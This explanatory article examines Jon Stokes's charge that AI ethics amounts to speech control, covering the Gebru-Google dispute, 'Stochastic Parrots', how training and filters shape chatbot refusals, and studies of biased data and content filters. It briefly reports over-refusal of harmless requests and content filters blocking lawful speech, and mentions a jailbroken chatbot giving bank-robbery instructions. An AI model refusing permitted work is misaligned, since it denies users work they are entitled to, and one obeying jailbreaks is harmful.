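# Jon Stokes's critique of AI ethics as speech control

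## Who Jon Stokes is and what the dispute is about

Jon Stokes is a technology writer and software engineer, best known as a co-founder of the news site Ars Technica. Since 2020 he has written and spoken about AI ethics, meaning research and advocacy on present harms of AI such as bias, discrimination, misinformation and concentrated power. He holds that much of this work is in practice an effort to police what AI systems produce and, through them, what people say. Researchers in the field describe it as the study of harms to people who played no part in building the systems. Evidence can settle part of the dispute, namely whether chatbot filters block lawful speech, who writes the rules, and who decides which values a model's answers express.

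Stokes and Ken Fisher created Ars Technica in 1998, according to The Washington Times' page on *Ars Technica*. An older profile, Big Think's *Jon Stokes*, lists a degree in computer engineering from Louisiana State University, two master's degrees in early Christian history from Harvard Divinity School, and doctoral study in the New Testament at the University of Chicago. His training in history is as relevant here as his engineering degree, because his criticism of AI ethics is largely a reading of texts and of the groups that produce them. He has run a newsletter on AI since 2021. He also has a commercial stake in the technology through Symbolic.ai, which he founded with Devin Wenig, a former chief executive of eBay. News Corp agreed to use the company's writing and research tool at Dow Jones Newswires, as ARY News reported in *Rupert Murdoch's News Corp taps Symbolic.ai to streamline financial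 news* (2026).

### Ethics, trust and safety, and AI safety

People sometimes confuse AI ethics with two neighbouring fields, trust and safety and AI safety. Trust and safety teams write and enforce a company's rules on what its product may show or produce; social networks had such teams long before chatbots. AI safety, in the narrower sense, is the effort to prevent catastrophe, including human extinction. The speaker in *Sociotechnical AI safety*, a talk on the research organisation FAR.AI's site, uses "safety" this way. An AI ethics researcher might measure whether a hiring model marks down women, while a trust-and-safety employee decides whether a chatbot may write a sex scene, and an AI safety researcher asks whether a future system could escape its developers' control.

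The word "safety" causes a good deal of the confusion, since companies use it both for declining to print a slur and for declining to help with a weapon. Some scholars also reject this distinction on principle. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues for judging all efforts to prevent or reduce harm from AI on their merits, including work on bias, misinformation and privacy. In practice, major AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety research while cutting their trust-and-safety teams, according to the *Science* article *AI safety on whose terms?*

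The camps also misread one another. An AI safety researcher jokes in the newsletter post *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one* that the ethics people take the safety people for accelerationists (those who want AI developed faster), while the accelerationists take the safety people for ethicists. Stokes (2023), himself an accelerationist, does distinguish the groups in *AI Safety*, but he calls them all "AI Safetyists". They are people worried about offensive or manipulative text, people who fear accidents in critical systems, and people who expect extinction. He counts himself in the second group. Readers therefore have to check which group's worry he means each time he uses the word "safety".

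### Where a chatbot's manners come from

Suppose a novelist asks a chatbot to write a speech for a segregationist sheriff in Alabama in 1963, in the words such a man would have used. The request is lawful and has an obvious literary purpose, and a faithful answer will contain ugly language. Five stages in building a chatbot affect what the novelist gets back.

A language model first learns patterns from text, most of it from the web. Simonite (2021) reports in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* that Google's BERT, a 2018 model, was trained on 3.3 billion words, and OpenAI's GPT-3, two years later, on almost half a trillion. That is too much for anyone to clean or even know in full, but engineers still decide which sources to use and which pages to discard. If they use a word list to delete every page that contains a slur, they lose hate forums, but also memoirs, trial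 records and novels from which the model could have learned the sheriff's voice. (Critics inside AI ethics also object to such lists.) If they keep everything, the model can write the speech, but it may also produce something similar when nobody asked for it.

After this training, a model continues text rather than answering questions. Lambert (2026) illustrates the difference in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, which had no further training, produced George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a deadline in an internet gambling law and a note on the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training, produced only the name and his dates in office. The difference comes from fine-tuning, which is further training to change how a finished model behaves. In its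 simplest form, developers assemble example requests with good answers and train the model to predict those answers piece by piece. Without fine-tuning, the novelist might get back a continuation of their own letter. Whoever prepares the examples also decides whether a request for repellent dialogue produces the dialogue, the dialogue with a warning, or a refusal.

The next stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which steers a model towards answers that human raters prefer. Raters compare answers to the same request. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to give higher scores to the kind of answer the raters chose, and adjust the chatbot so that its answers score well. In a common version, the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that raters prefer answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(a−b)), where a and b are their scores. If raters pick a toned-down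 sheriff's speech over a blunt one in three comparisons out of four, the toned-down speech ends up about 1.1 points ahead, and training moves the chatbot in its direction. The result depends heavily on the raters' instructions and on how the model generalises from their choices, because raters who mark down slurs in ordinary conversation can leave behind a model that avoids them in fiction. Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective", and his book treats over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, as one result of optimising too hard against it.

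Most of what RLHF adds has nothing to do with taboo. Lambert's examples include a brusque and a sympathetic reply to someone panicking about a presentation. The procedure that trains a model to give the sympathetic reply can also train it to stay silent about race. Zajko (2025), in *Autocompleting inequality*, analyses fine-tuning as "a process of social ordering", in which human labour makes a model's output fit somebody's idea of safety. That description fits Stokes's suspicion well, though Zajko's subject is inequality.

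After training, the company that runs the chatbot, or a business that builds a product on it, can add instructions before the user's message that are normally hidden from the user. These might require a homework helper to keep all language fit for children, or allow a tool for novelists to use period speech. The same model can therefore give the same novelist different answers under different instructions, and a product manager can change the instructions in an afternoon without retraining the model.

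The last stage is the content filter, a separate check on the request, the answer or both. Typically a classifier assigns a score for, say, hateful content, and the product blocks anything above a threshold. People choose that threshold and label the examples used to train the classifier. A filter that checks only a character's finished speech receives a paragraph of racial abuse without the context of the novel. Simonite reports that Inioluwa Deborah Raji helped build a system at the startup Clarifai to detect photographs containing nudity or violence. Her team discovered that it flagged images of people of colour more often, because they appeared more often in the pornography and other material used as training data. Raji, who later became a prominent AI ethics researcher, was troubled that the filter blocked too much.

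A novelist who receives a refusal usually cannot tell which stage produced it. Different people made choices at the five stages: data engineers, contract raters, the people who wrote the raters' guidelines, product managers, and outside developers. None of them necessarily works in AI ethics, so Stokes's charge requires a link between the field's ideas and those particular decisions. RLHF became widely known only with ChatGPT, at the end of 2022. When Stokes took up the subject two years earlier, the argument was mostly about training data.

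### Timnit Gebru's exit from Google

A fight over a research paper drew Stokes in. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, joined Google in September 2018 and led its Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. Earlier that year, she and Joy Buolamwini, then at MIT, had published evidence that commercial services for identifying gender from faces were nearly perfect on white men and highly inaccurate on Black women. In September 2020, Gebru and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, agreed to write about the risks of large language models, which Google was then building into its search engine. They wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots: Can Language Models Be Too Big?" with Mitchell and other co-authors.

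In November, by Simonite's account, a Google vice president named Megan Kacholia ordered Gebru to retract the paper or remove the names of its Google authors. Gebru's manager read her a list of objections that he had orders not to send her. She sent a six-page reply, then offered to take her own name off if Google told her who had reviewed the work and how, and set up a more transparent process for future research. Otherwise she would leave, once she had made sure that her team would not suffer too much. The same day she wrote to an internal mailing list for women, accusing the company of "silencing marginalized voices" and urging colleagues to think about pressure from outside the company. Platformer printed that message in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. Kacholia rejected the offer the next day, writing that "the end of your employment should happen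 faster than your email reflects" and citing the message to the list as conduct unfit for a manager.

Google says Gebru resigned. Fortune (2020) reported that Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI research, told staff she had offered to resign and the company had accepted. He added that the paper "ignored too much relevant research". Gebru says Google fired her. She told MIT Technology Review that December that she had learned of her departure from the people who reported to her, and that the objections to the paper came from unknown people with the power to shut research down, not from peer review. The emails partly support both accounts. Gebru had threatened to leave if her conditions were not met, but she had not left, and Google chose both the date and the grounds.

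It remains unclear why Google acted so fast, and Simonite could not establish who had decided to suppress the paper. Dean repeatedly complained that one of its eight sections did not cite newer work on making models use less energy, but researchers pointed out that missing citations normally lead to a revision. Reviewers accepted the paper for a 2021 conference on fairness and technology. Google fired Mitchell that February, alleging that she had taken confidential documents out of the company. Gebru later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute.

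By mid-December more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 others had signed a petition that called her dismissal "unprecedented research censorship". In this episode, the AI ethics side complained about controlled speech, and its complaint was against an employer.

### The argument of "Stochastic Parrots"

Bender, Gebru and their co-authors drew on earlier research, with 128 citations in the draft by Gebru's count, and reported no new experiments. They argued against building ever larger models without considering the drawbacks of size. One drawback is energy use, since training can occupy thousands of powerful processors. Another is that a collection of text that runs to hundreds of billions of words is too big for its owners to document, and without documentation nobody can audit it.

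The paper argues that people with social privilege are overrepresented in text on the web, so the training data "includes encoded biases, many already recognized as harmful". Adding more data from the same sources does not fix this. The paper's title refers to its remaining claim, that a language model repeats statistical patterns of words without understanding what they imply, as a parrot does. Readers habitually attribute meaning to fluent text, so a slur or stereotype that no one intended can affect them as if a person had meant it.

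The most contested point in the paper is whether language models understand anything, but its warning about harm does not wholly depend on that. A stereotype in a reference letter can harm the applicant whether or not the model understands anything. Stokes quoted the passages on bias and on readers' habits in a March 2021 essay, which a blog partly reposted as *If A Representation Is "A Bid For Power" Then Google Already Rules The World* (2021). His main objection was that such claims were old, rather than that they were false.

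### The podcast and its corrections

Stokes first discussed the affair publicly at length in December 2020, as the guest on *What In The Everloving Name Of Diversity, Equity, And Inclusion Is Going...* (2020), an episode of Blocked and Reported, a podcast about internet controversies. The hosts, Katie Herzog and Jesse Singal, brought him on as someone much better connected in the tech world than they were, and then had to publish several corrections.

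Stokes had described Gebru's background as sociology with some computer science. The hosts wrote that he had this backwards, since her doctorate is from Stanford's AI laboratory and some of her work intersects with sociology. He had also said that she studied at MIT, but all her degrees are from Stanford. He said he thought she had been at Google since 2016, which the hosts corrected first to 2019 and then to 2018.

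Stokes's account, which he presented as informed speculation, depended on the date. He said that Dean promised Gebru and her allies in 2016 that they could do ethical work, and that Google then shifted its focus to AI and their research became a liability. But Google had announced that it would be an "AI first" company in 2016, well before Gebru arrived. The hosts cut the passages from the recording and took the blame for letting the errors through.

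These mistakes make Stokes less reliable on what happened inside Google. They matter less for his reading of the paper, which anyone can check against the text. The motive he guessed at was also plausible, since one Google employee told Simonite that resistance to research grew the closer it came to search and advertising. When Stokes started his newsletter in 2021, he spent much of his early effort studying Gebru and the researchers around her. By 2023 he was scathing about her, though he still credited her "with raising some important issues in AI ethics".

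## Stokes's case against AI ethics

Stokes made his case mainly in two newsletter essays. In the first, from March 2021, he responded to "Stochastic Parrots" and the literature around it, and conceded a good deal. In the second, from March 2023, he sorted everyone with an opinion about AI into camps and made fun of most of them. The charge of speech control draws on both essays, and readers have to piece some of it together.

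### The Colosseum

In 2021 Stokes agreed with AI ethics researchers that a language model can strengthen the social order it learned from. For example, if most advertisements for nurses in the training text address women, a model will tend to write new ones the same way. When hospitals post them, fewer men apply, and the next model trains on a web with even more such advertisements. Stokes pointed out that Cathy O'Neil had described this feedback loop in her 2016 book *Weapons of Math Destruction*. He also borrowed a phrase from the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who called financial models "an engine, not a camera". In MacKenzie's best-known case, market prices moved closer to an options-pricing formula after traders began to use it.

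None of this surprised Stokes, who had trained as a historian. The Roman Colosseum displayed the social order in its seating, with senators near the sand and the poor at the top, and in the choice of who fought and died there. Stokes described Google's language model as the same sort of thing, a "massively complex and expensive public display of cultural power", in the essay reposted as *If A Representation Is "A Bid For Power" Then Google Already Rules*. He complained that, "unless I've missed something major", a "very big chunk" of AI ethics restates the age-old truth that expensive public representations of a hierarchy help to keep it in place.

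Stokes arguably overlooked the researchers' measurements. Someone who knows about the Colosseum still doesn't know how often a commercial service misreads the faces of Black women, so Gebru and Buolamwini had to test the services. Nor can an employer tell from that history whether a particular hiring model marks down women, or whether different training data would help. The objection is stronger against work that argues from general principles, as "Stochastic Parrots" mostly did. Even there, a claim's age makes it less original but doesn't affect how much harm it describes.

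### The camps of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Stokes had been drafting his second essay, *AI Safety*, as an "ethnography" of the field, and he reworked it around the letter on the day he had meant to publish. About half of the essay is a technical objection. Stokes argues that nobody knew how to measure "more powerful", and he compares the letter to asking carmakers to stop building faster cars until somebody worked out what speed was. The other half maps out the people in the debate.

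| Camp | What its members fear or believe, according to Stokes | Whom he places there |
|---|---|---|
| Language police | Offensive text, disinformation, phishing and other manipulation | Gary Marcus; most disinformation and diversity advocates in media and academia |
| Chernobylists | Accidents when people connect poorly understood models to critical systems or weapons | David Chapman; Stokes himself |
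| X-riskers | The end of humanity once a machine reaches general intelligence | Eliezer Yudkowsky; many rationalists and effective altruists |
| Boomers | AI as a tool of the other political side | Unnamed people on the left and the right |
| Intelligence Deniers | AI as a marketing trick, and "intelligence" as a racist idea | Emily Bender; Timnit Gebru |

Stokes uses "boomers" to mean people of any age who have just learned about the subject and fit it into their existing political loyalties.

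Stokes's accusation of speech control falls on the camp he calls the language police, which mostly consists of commentators. He describes most of them as people who are "not deep into AI professionally" but have opinions about it. The only member he names is Marcus, whom he calls an AI ethicist, though Marcus is a cognitive scientist best known for arguing that language models are unreliable. Bender and Gebru, the two AI ethics researchers Stokes discusses at most length, belong to a different camp. He does, however, expect infighting among the Intelligence Deniers to drive their allies to the language police, and he thinks the Deniers have little to contribute once a conversation moves past offensive words.

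Other observers described the camps differently. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), an academic response to the same letter, describes a new "identity-based conflict" between people most concerned about AI's existing social effects and people most concerned about future risks from powerful systems. That supports Stokes's view that people were picking sides by tribe, but his Chernobylists do not fit easily on either side. Stokes also calls the language police and the x-riskers longstanding enemies who agreed, for now, on regulating or slowing AI. In *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, a safety researcher remembers less hostility from the safety side and jokes that the safety people wanted to be friends with everyone.

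Stokes corrected his description of the x-riskers within hours. A reader objected that many of them consider doom a serious possibility rather than a certainty, and he added a note saying so "in the interest of fairness". He added no such note about the language police or the Intelligence Deniers, although he had described them just as broadly.

### Petty words and bank robbers

Speaking for the Chernobylists, Stokes calls worries about toxic language "picayune", or petty, and fears of mass disinformation campaigns overblown. He is more afraid that somebody will deploy a system that kills a lot of people, perhaps in an industrial accident or through a medical model that gets certain drug interactions wrong for a long time before anyone notices.

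But Stokes doesn't estimate how much false text the models produce, whom it persuades, or how often a stereotype deprives someone of a job. He also doesn't estimate how likely the accidents he describes are. Almost any harm looks small next to mass death, but cities still inspect restaurants even though food poisoning is minor compared with a burst dam. His comparison could justify spending more on accidents than on offensive text, but it can't show that offensive text deserves no attention. He offers even less support for his position on disinformation.

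In a comic passage, Stokes imagines an argument with an x-risker who has seen a jailbroken chatbot, one that a user has tricked past its restrictions, give detailed instructions for robbing a bank. The x-risker asks him to picture a stronger model explaining how to build a nuclear weapon. Stokes answers that the robbery instructions are not real, since nobody becomes a successful bank robber by reading them. The x-risker tells him to imagine that they were. Stokes asks why they shouldn't instead imagine a godlike AI that loves us and tells us how to live forever. The x-risker returns to nuclear weapons, and Stokes recommends some pictures of Snoop Dogg that he made with AI. He proposes a "Stokes's Law", under which any online argument about AI safety will, if it runs long enough, almost certainly produce a comparison to nuclear weapons.

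He argues that each side is reacting to a different imagined machine, because the one they are arguing about does not exist yet. The exchange also contains a sensible principle about speech, that instructions are dangerous only if they let someone do what they could not do before, so a filter that blocks useless instructions for a robbery protects nobody.

That principle does not carry over to the language police, and Stokes does not try to apply it to them. Unlike a recipe, a stereotype needs no hidden expertise to do harm. If it does harm, it does so by shaping what readers believe or how they treat someone. For example, a biased reference letter can keep an applicant from getting a job without containing any usable instructions.

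His reply to the x-risker also depends on the instructions staying useless, but elsewhere in the same essay he expects models to improve quickly. He predicts that the Intelligence Deniers will drift to the fringes because the models "just keep getting more capable", and in a postscript he speculates that GPT-5 might reach something closer to superhuman intelligence. So he cannot easily dismiss the x-risker's stronger chatbot as pure fantasy.

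### Paid to correct other people

Stokes comes closest to a direct charge of speech control in an aside about why the language police differ from left-wing Boomers, with whom they overlap. He attributes the difference to the language police's jobs in media and academia, which he calls "sinecures where they're paid to tell everyone to stop using certain words". A sinecure is a paid job that involves little work.

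He names no such post, employer or instruction, so the remark is a jibe, but it implies a hypothesis that people who are paid to find offensive language will keep finding it, whether or not it does much harm. That is possible, and one could test it by comparing their complaints with measured harm. The same suspicion applies to a founder who sells AI tools and thinks the risks of offensive output are small, so it does not obviously favour either side.

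A bigger problem for the charge is that the people in these jobs are professors and journalists, who do not set a chatbot's rules. The essay also gives no example of a company changing those rules in response to criticism.

### What he mocks on his own side

Stokes calls himself "anti-woke", but he counts the conservative complaint that chatbots have a left-wing bias among the reflexes of right-wing Boomers. In his parody, they reason that big technology companies made AI, that those companies and ChatGPT are woke, that woke is bad, and that AI is therefore bad "by transitivity". He gives left-wing Boomers a matching chain of reasoning in which the capitalists are the villains.

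Stokes is parodying the inference from "ChatGPT leans left" to "AI is bad". As an accelerationist, he plainly rejects that inference, but a person could reject it and still believe that ChatGPT leans left. Stokes does not say in the essay whether he believes this. He says people should take AI safety on its own terms rather than through the culture war, but "language police" is itself a culture-war label, which he uses to sort people by the politics he expects them to have.

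Stokes also distinguishes the language police from the Intelligence Deniers by the remedies they want. He says the Intelligence Deniers condemn technical fixes as "techno-solutionism". In his account, if an engineer proposes a fix for a model that prints stereotypes or fails to recognise dark-skinned faces, they accuse the engineer of defending the status quo and insist that only a complete reform of society will solve the problem.

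If Bender and Gebru reject technical remedies, they are unlikely to be the ones demanding more content filters, which are a technical remedy, as are fine-tuning and bias mitigation. Stokes's complaint would then have to be that they obstruct useful repairs. That complaint is serious, but it is close to the opposite of the charge that they control what chatbots produce.

Stokes's description of the camp is also doubtful. "Stochastic Parrots" calls for better documentation of training data, a practical measure that does not require a revolution first. Stokes introduces the camp with a hypothetical person who believes that IQ is a racist fiction, then works out what such a person would have to think about AI. But Bender's doubts about machine understanding have a basis in linguistics, and someone could share them without having an opinion about IQ.

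### Who should make the rules

The 2023 essay does not cover when a chatbot should refuse a request or how a content filter should work. It mentions RLHF once, in a list of areas where OpenAI had improved GPT-4, and image generators only in jokes. Google paused Gemini's generation of images of people almost eleven months after the essay, a decision Raghavan (2024) explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*.

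Stokes says more about regulation. The open letter asked for new AI regulators, audits, liability for harm, and tracking of powerful systems and large computing clusters. He thought these proposals were unserious, mainly because regulators would be policing a quantity that nobody could measure. Developers can also make models stronger through many small improvements, and he saw no way to prevent those without "massively invasive" rules. His worry here is about the liberty of researchers and engineers. He would respond to the problems AI causes by continuing to build it and using it to counter them.

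Stokes expected everyone to side with either the accelerationists or a "Butlerian" movement, named after the crusade against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. This leaves little room for people who want to repair AI and go on using it, such as an auditor who finds that a hiring model marks down women and helps the company retrain it. Much of the work on bias mitigation is of this kind.

Stokes returned to the subject in June 2023 with *How To Regulate AI, If You Must* (2023), an essay that RealClearBooks excerpted. He opens by predicting that governments will certainly make rules for AI, that the rules will suit the problems of the past, and that people will mostly regret them. He adds that he is "by and large not a fan of the people who are making the rules". He does not name these people, and they may not be the language police, since much of his writing that spring was about people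 who feared extinction from AI. In May, for instance, he recommended an article by Jon Askonas and Samuel Hammond as a sensible answer to "AI doomer alarmism".

In the same opening, Stokes says that "those of us building in and writing about AI right now" have the chance to set the terms instead. He presents this as an opportunity rather than a right, and he does not say how anyone else would get a vote. AI ethics researchers also write about AI, and some of them build it, so this description fits them as well as him. He comes closer to a principle in the March essay, where he recalls watching a quarrel on Twitter and finding himself cheering for a far-left account whose politics he detests, because its owner was worried about the anti-democratic implications of technocrats controlling AI.

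### The argument in steps

The following reconstruction combines the two essays. Stokes states only the first five premises, but his charge of speech control also depends on the other four.

1. Large models absorb the social order recorded in their training text and, when a powerful company releases them, help to keep that order in place. (2021)
2. Costly public displays have always done this, so much of AI ethics restates an old truth. (2021)
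3. The language police worry about offensive, false and manipulative text. (2023)
4. They hold posts that pay them to tell other people which words to avoid. (2023, without evidence)
5. The harms they worry about are small compared with accidents in critical systems. (2023, by comparison only)
6. AI ethics researchers and the language police are engaged in the same effort. (Unstated)
7. Companies change what their models will write because of that effort. (Unstated)
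8. A company that restricts what its model will write also restricts what people can say or read. (Unstated)
9. Those restrictions cost the public more than the harms they prevent. (Unstated)

These unstated premises would imply that much of AI ethics is in practice a way of controlling speech, and a bad one. The five stated premises alone support at most the conclusion that AI ethics is unoriginal and that some commentators are paid to raise needless concerns.

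Stokes's own map gives AI ethics researchers and the language police different members and different attitudes to technical fixes, which is a reason not to treat them as one effort. Whether companies act on their criticism is a factual question, and nothing he wrote about offensive text in either year settles it. The claim that limiting a model's output limits people's speech is partly true. A novelist whose chatbot refuses to write a segregationist sheriff's speech loses a tool but is still free to write the speech by hand. The loss grows as more people draft, search and read through a handful of models, because a topic that all of those models avoid becomes harder to write about and find. Whether the loss outweighs the benefit depends on how large the harms are, and Stokes takes different positions on that in his two essays.

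### Can a stereotype in the Colosseum be petty?

In 2021 Stokes held that a large language model is a powerful public display that helps to perpetuate a hierarchy, but in 2023 he called worries about toxic language petty. If the display is that powerful, the stereotypes in it are part of how it works, and it is hard to see why they should be trivial. Others have started from a similar premise and ended up alarmed. In *Gramsci's Nightmare*, a talk given in Copenhagen in November 2025 that drew partly on Gebru's work, the media scholar Ethan Zuckerman (2025) treats language models as a way of automating cultural hegemony. This is the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci's term for power that works by making a ruling group's outlook seem like common sense.

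Stokes gives no sign of having changed his mind between the essays, and in 2023 he refers readers to his 2021 writing.

A better defence distinguishes what a chatbot writes by default from what a user coaxes out of it. Tens of thousands of people saw the seating in the Colosseum at once, whereas a coaxed slur may have an audience of one. Stokes has x-riskers scoff at this kind of case, a model "coaxed into printing a racial stereotype", and he may well share their impatience. The defence works for coaxed slurs but not for defaults such as the nursing advertisement that addresses women, because millions of users get some version of that text and few of them notice anything odd. "Stochastic Parrots" was chiefly about those defaults.

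He could also say that he meant petty by comparison, and that a real harm can still be much smaller than a disaster. This is consistent, but it fits poorly with his own example of a disaster, a medical model that mishandles drug interactions. That model does its damage through many small errors that nobody connects for a long time, and a biased model does damage in the same way. If the medical model's errors fell mainly on women, because the trials in its training text had enrolled mostly men, the case would concern both the Chernobylists and AI ethics.

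The Colosseum comparison gives Stokes one strong point, though he would have to withdraw the word "picayune" to use it. If a widely used model displays cultural power, then the people who adjust it hold some of that power, even when they are removing stereotypes. He could then ask who chose them, what they removed, and whether anyone outside the company can check. Gebru asked Google similar questions in 2020 about who had reviewed her paper and how.

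## How AI ethics researchers answer

Bender, Gebru, Mitchell and Marcus do not appear to have replied to Stokes. They and others in the field have answered similar arguments in their published work, though not in response to him.

### Harms without offensive words

AI ethics researchers commonly distinguish harms of allocation from harms of representation. A system causes a harm of allocation when it unfairly denies people something they need, such as a job, a loan or their liberty. It causes a harm of representation when it demeans a group or leaves it out. A model that rejects a qualified applicant because of her name causes a harm of allocation, even if it never produces an offensive word.

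Hiring is a good place to measure such harms, because researchers can change an applicant's name and keep the rest of the résumé the same. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) applied this method, which economists use to detect discrimination by human employers, to fourteen language models released over three years. They tested each model on 24,024 paired job postings. The direction of the racial bias reversed between model generations. Models that favoured names associated with white people also tended to favour men's names.

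*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) links hiring discrimination by AI models to how they are trained. The models it tested favoured female and Black candidates and penalised disabled ones. These effects were small in models trained only on ordinary text and much larger in models that developers had fine-tuned to follow human norms and preferences. The harm to a disabled applicant who loses a job this way is not "picayune". The result is also awkward for AI ethics, because it suggests that training meant to make models behave better can make them discriminate more.

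Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) studied a harm of representation in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, measuring a stereotype in a model and then looking for its source. They gave a question-answering model 294,000 questions that each compared people of two ethnicities. One question described an Arab woman and a Jewish woman taking classes together and asked which was a bad driver. Nothing in the question favours either answer, but over the whole set the model favoured Jewish people over Arabs. The researchers then checked C4, a large collection of web text that developers use for training. In paragraphs that mentioned "Jewish", 73.2% of the emotionally charged words were positive, against 65.7% for "Arab". The gap was smaller in New York Times articles, at 4.5 points, and absent in articles from Al Jazeera.

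That is a correlation, and the test forced the model to pick someone, but it still tells a developer where to look.

Much of the field's writing concerns decisions about people rather than text. Gebru's *Race and Gender* begins with face recognition for mass surveillance, predictions of who will reoffend, and automated medical diagnosis. In a 2023 opinion article for Scientific American, Bender and Alex Hanna, the research director at Gebru's institute, DAIR, warned about heavier policing of Black and Indigenous families. Even Stokes's list of the Intelligence Deniers' complaints, in *AI Safety*, includes face recognition, police use and the profiling of people as well as stereotyped text. These examples are some evidence against the idea that the field is mainly concerned with words, though they aren't a count of its papers. The commentators Stokes calls the language police may still be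 interested in words in just the way he describes.

### Researchers against the word list

C4 is a collection of web text taken from an April 2019 snapshot. Its makers removed every page that contained a word from the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, by Bender, Gebru and colleagues, uses C4 as an example of how filtering goes wrong. According to Startwords, a digital humanities journal at Princeton, their point is that the filter also removed discussions of the words, including direct criticism of them, so the collection remained sexist and racist in subtler ways. For example, such a filter deletes an essay by a gay man on why he uses a reclaimed slur but keeps a politely worded page arguing that gay people should not teach.

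Dodge and colleagues, including Margaret Mitchell, tested the list's effect by building C4 with and without it. The list cut the collection from 395 million documents to 365 million and from 198 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) to 156 billion, a loss of under 8% of the documents but 21% of the text. The deleted documents averaged about 1,400 tokens and the surviving ones about 430, presumably because a long document has more chances to contain a listed word. The researchers also found that the list disproportionately removed text in African American English and text about LGBTQ+ people. Dodge advises against using block lists on web text, according to a textbook from eCampusOntario.

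Besides filtering the training data, developers can make a model less offensive by "detoxifying" it, which means steering it away from text that a classifier would label toxic. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) gave detoxified models openings in different dialects and with different group names, then judged the quality of the continuations using automatic measures and human readers. Detoxification made the models worse, especially on African American English and on text that mentioned minorities. The researchers traced this to misleading patterns in the data used to define toxicity. If the examples labelled toxic often contain the word "gay", for instance, a system can learn to avoid the word rather than the abuse.

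Newer work has mostly confirmed the bias but made its size harder to judge. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) ran seven filters over web text that mentions people with Wikipedia entries. The C4 word list removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. Three toxicity classifiers each removed less than 1% of mentions of any group. Among Western women, the occupation the filters removed most was pornographic actor, so part of the gap comes from pornography that many developers would want to exclude anyway.

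The largest losses in that experiment came from filters that don't look for offensive language. One kept only text that resembled web pages popular on Reddit, an engineer's stand-in for good writing. It removed between 33% and 45% of mentions, depending on the group, far more than a list of rude words did. It removed a larger share of mentions of men than of women, and it kept about 69% of the sentences that other filters had flagged as harmful.

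In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to content filters. They tested Meta's Llama Guard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and the academic filter MD-Judge, alongside the C4 list and three other filters for training data.

| Share of sentences flagged | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
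| Llama Guard | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

These figures compare groups only within sentences that at least one training-data filter had already flagged, so they do not show that Llama Guard blocks 38% of everything people write about transgender people. A list of racist and misogynist slurs showed a slight difference in the opposite direction, apparently because it contains no words connected with transgender people.

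Two linguistics students also read 500 of the sentences. They would have kept 88.5% of what the training-data filters flagged and 91.3% of what the content filters flagged. The sample deliberately included many cases on which the systems disagreed, so the error rate in ordinary use could be much lower. All three content filters marked as unsafe a sentence that Stokes could have used as an example. It accused the Democratic Party of letting in foreigners under the guise of asylum to help its voter drive. A student objected that removing it would mean the "loss of some political points of view".

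AI ethics researchers have complained about blocked speech for years, with better evidence than Stokes offers. But they mostly want more accurate filters, while someone who distrusts the whole enterprise wants fewer of them. A filter that learned to allow reclaimed slurs could still block the novelist's segregationist sheriff. Stranisci and colleagues worry that people will misuse their findings to argue against measures to combat hate speech. Their students' choices show that people who replace word lists still use a lot of discretion. The students marked an advertisement for webcam sex for removal because it objectified sex workers, but wanted to keep one for call girls in Hyderabad because sex workers might feel unrepresented without it.

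Stranisci and Hardmeier credit "Stochastic Parrots" with leading developers to filter their training data. That would supply part of the link between AI ethics and company decisions that Stokes's argument lacks. But one of their main examples, the C4 dataset, already existed when Bender and Gebru wrote "Stochastic Parrots", which criticised C4's filter. Stranisci and Hardmeier also found that interest in filtering training data later fell sharply, as developers turned to controlling models after training.

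### Holding companies to account

According to TIME's *Timnit Gebru on Not Waiting for Big Tech to Fix AI* (2022), by January 2022 Gebru wanted the field to look beyond biased systems and ask who has the power to decide AI's future. That question is close to the best one Stokes's Colosseum comparison raises. She and her co-authors gave their answer in March 2023, after the Future of Life Institute's pause letter cited "Stochastic Parrots" in support of a cause they rejected.

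Gebru, Bender, Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major replied to the AI pause letter with a public statement. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* attributes the harms of AI to "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems", not to the machines. It lists the exploitation of workers, data theft and the concentration of power among those harms. Coldewey (2023), in *Ethicists fire back at 'AI Pause' letter*, quotes their demands at length. They wanted regulation that would make companies document and disclose their training data and model designs, and make clear when people are looking at synthetic media. They also wanted builders to be "accountable for the outputs produced by their products". Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* reported that they supported some of the letter's proposals, including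 watermarks for synthetic media.

Stokes and the ethicists agreed about the letter more than his essay suggests. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell complained that it was unclear what counted as "more powerful than GPT4". Stokes based half of *AI Safety* on the same objection.

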